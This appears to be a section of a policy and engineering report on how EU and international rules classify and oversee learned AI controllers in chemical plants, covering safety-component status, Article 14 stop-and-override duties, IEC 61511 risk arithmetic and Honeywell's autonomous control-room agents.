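Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a controller that is part of a regulated product can be a "safety component" even if its intended function isn't safety. One example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. It is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Failure here includes drift and unstable performance.

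By the same reasoning, the classification of an industrial controller could depend on the equipment around it. If an independent shutdown system can stop every dangerous action, a controller failure may only interrupt production. At Toledo, where the designers' overflow interlock was missing, a learned controller that opened the wrong valve could have sent naphtha to the furnaces. A vendor who sells the same program to both kinds of plant may not know which category it belongs in.

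The draft guidelines also treat detecting abnormal behaviour and triggering a safe stop as safety functions. A learned monitor that shuts down a regulated machine could therefore count as a safety component even if the learned controller it supervises does not. This classification is defensible, because people rely on the monitor for protection, but it could discourage vendors from adding one.

For infrastructure, the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page are harder to reconcile. An AI system is high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A system that warns operators of likely outages isn't high-risk either, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. This reasoning omits missed warnings, which become dangerous once operators rely on the system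 to alert them. The Commission's own draft on products lists false negatives as a kind of failure.

The July 2026 regulation may require a broader reading of "safety component". It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a waterworks might use a learned controller to find the cheapest adequate chlorine dose. The controller's purpose is to save money, but it would seem to be a safety component because a bad dose could make people ill. The draft guidelines predate this change, and their section on infrastructure focuses on systems that directly protect it.

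The postponement may also discourage owners from updating controllers that have drifted, as the 2025 guidance advises. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. New units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. It is unclear whether retraining a controller on new data would count as a significant change and so end the exemption.

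### Machines and the Machinery Regulation

Machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors that lawmakers removed from the AI Act's main framework, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, already includes rules for control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. These systems must not take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and those that use machine learning to perform safety functions require outside assessment.

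These provisions suit a robot arm better than a distillation column. Engineers can fence off the space an arm moves in, but a column can overheat while every valve stays in its normal range. The regulation covers the pumps and compressors around a column more clearly than the column itself.

The European Commission must now add requirements that reflect the AI Act's, including those on human oversight. The new requirements must apply by August 2028. Until they do, machine builders have only the regulation's own provisions on AI. Builders may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the new requirements.

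### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest binding equivalent to the agencies' advice on human control. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to override the system and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

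When an operator switches off a learned controller, the process continues. If the steam valve is 70% open, the column keeps boiling. A provider could make the stop button transfer the valve to a PID loop or close the steam supply. A button that just freezes the valve would meet the requirement only if the column were safe with the valve in that position.

Article 14, like the guidance, doesn't set a takeover time or require drills. Under Article 26, the company using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A plant could reasonably take this to include regular practice under manual control, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

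Companies have a much lighter duty for other AI systems. They must take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate these systems, but the July 2026 regulation specifies that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Even an operator who understands how a neural network works could be unable to run the column.

General safety law fills some of this gap. In the United States, OSHA's process safety rule requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes in technology before making them, and to give operators refresher training at least every three years. The rule applies whatever kind of controller the plant uses. But an operator could complete this training without ever taking over from the learned controller.

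### How the safety standards treat control failures

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Regulators commonly treat it as accepted good practice, though it isn't a law. It handles the risk from a control system numerically, by combining how often that system causes a dangerous situation with how often the safety system fails to respond.

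Engineers may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless that system itself meets the standard. If such a failure raises the pressure in a column, and the shutdown function fails at most once in 100 demands, the pressure goes unchecked about once in 1,100 years. If a new feedstock makes a learned controller cause the same problem once a year, the pressure goes unchecked about once in 100 years, which is 11 times as often, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before.

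The calculation therefore depends on an estimate that distribution shift can make wrong, and evidence for the estimate is hard to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours, a plant would need to run it for about 34 years without such a failure. The ENEOS controller has run for just over four years. A learned controller fitted to one column has only its own service record, whereas conventional control systems have long records from many similar plants.

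When safety engineers count on an operator's response to an alarm, they commonly credit it with reducing the risk by no more than a factor of ten, and only if the operator has enough time to diagnose the problem and act. The nine agencies could have used this method for the handoff to operators, though with learned controllers the usual credit may be too generous if operators are out of practice.

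Standards for AI in safety functions are less developed. CISA and its partners note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the three they list concern cybersecurity. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses AI and functional safety more directly. It describes three groups: AI that performs a safety function, AI that can only affect one indirectly, and AI that designers have separated well enough to have no effect on one. A learned controller that moves a column's valves would usually belong to the second group, since it can make the safety system act more often.

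The report describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor that would set requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Until engineers have these, it is simplest to keep learned components out of the safety system and assume that the learned controller will sometimes fail.

### Plans for autonomous control rooms

The agencies advise limiting active control, but some companies are extending it. The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili already move valves without approval for each action. In June 2026, the US company Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform whose AI agents are meant to detect and resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept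 at the petrochemical company Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi.

Honeywell's president of process automation says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". Borouge sees potential for gains in efficiency and reliability but will do further work before deciding how widely to use the technology. The announcement does not give the number of upsets the agents handled.

The strongest argument for active control is that human approval can be a poor safeguard. It slows the response and adds to the operator's work, and experiments show that people often approve wrong advice. ENEOS has run a column under active control for years without a reported serious problem. During an alarm flood like Toledo's, an agent that correctly identified the source of the naphtha could close a valve before an operator had read the alarms.

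Honeywell also argues that experienced operators are retiring and that its agents can help less experienced staff run a plant with comparable knowledge. The shortage of skilled operators is a problem, and a plant without enough of them may be safer with automatic help.

But the same plan could make the handoff worse. Honeywell expects each operator to take on a wider range of responsibilities. If a loss of steam upsets several units at once, the agents may hand all of them to one person, who has less experience than past operators and has rarely dealt with even an ordinary upset.

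The ENEOS record provides little evidence about this use, because that controller mainly does routine work, while Honeywell's agents are meant to handle abnormal situations. A wrong diagnosis during an upset can do more harm than an inefficient valve position during routine operation.

NSA (2025) summarizes the guidance somewhat more narrowly than the full text, asking for a human in the loop in "critical decisions". Requiring a person for those decisions is better than requiring one for every active use of AI, provided the person has enough time to decide. Requiring approval for every move would add little safety on a slow column that has limits on each valve, a tested automatic fallback and an independent shutdown system. An agent that diagnoses upsets across a whole plant needs much more evidence before it acts alone. Honeywell and Borouge could begin to supply that evidence by publishing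 how many upsets the agents resolved, how many they made worse, and how long the operators took to recover from the rest.
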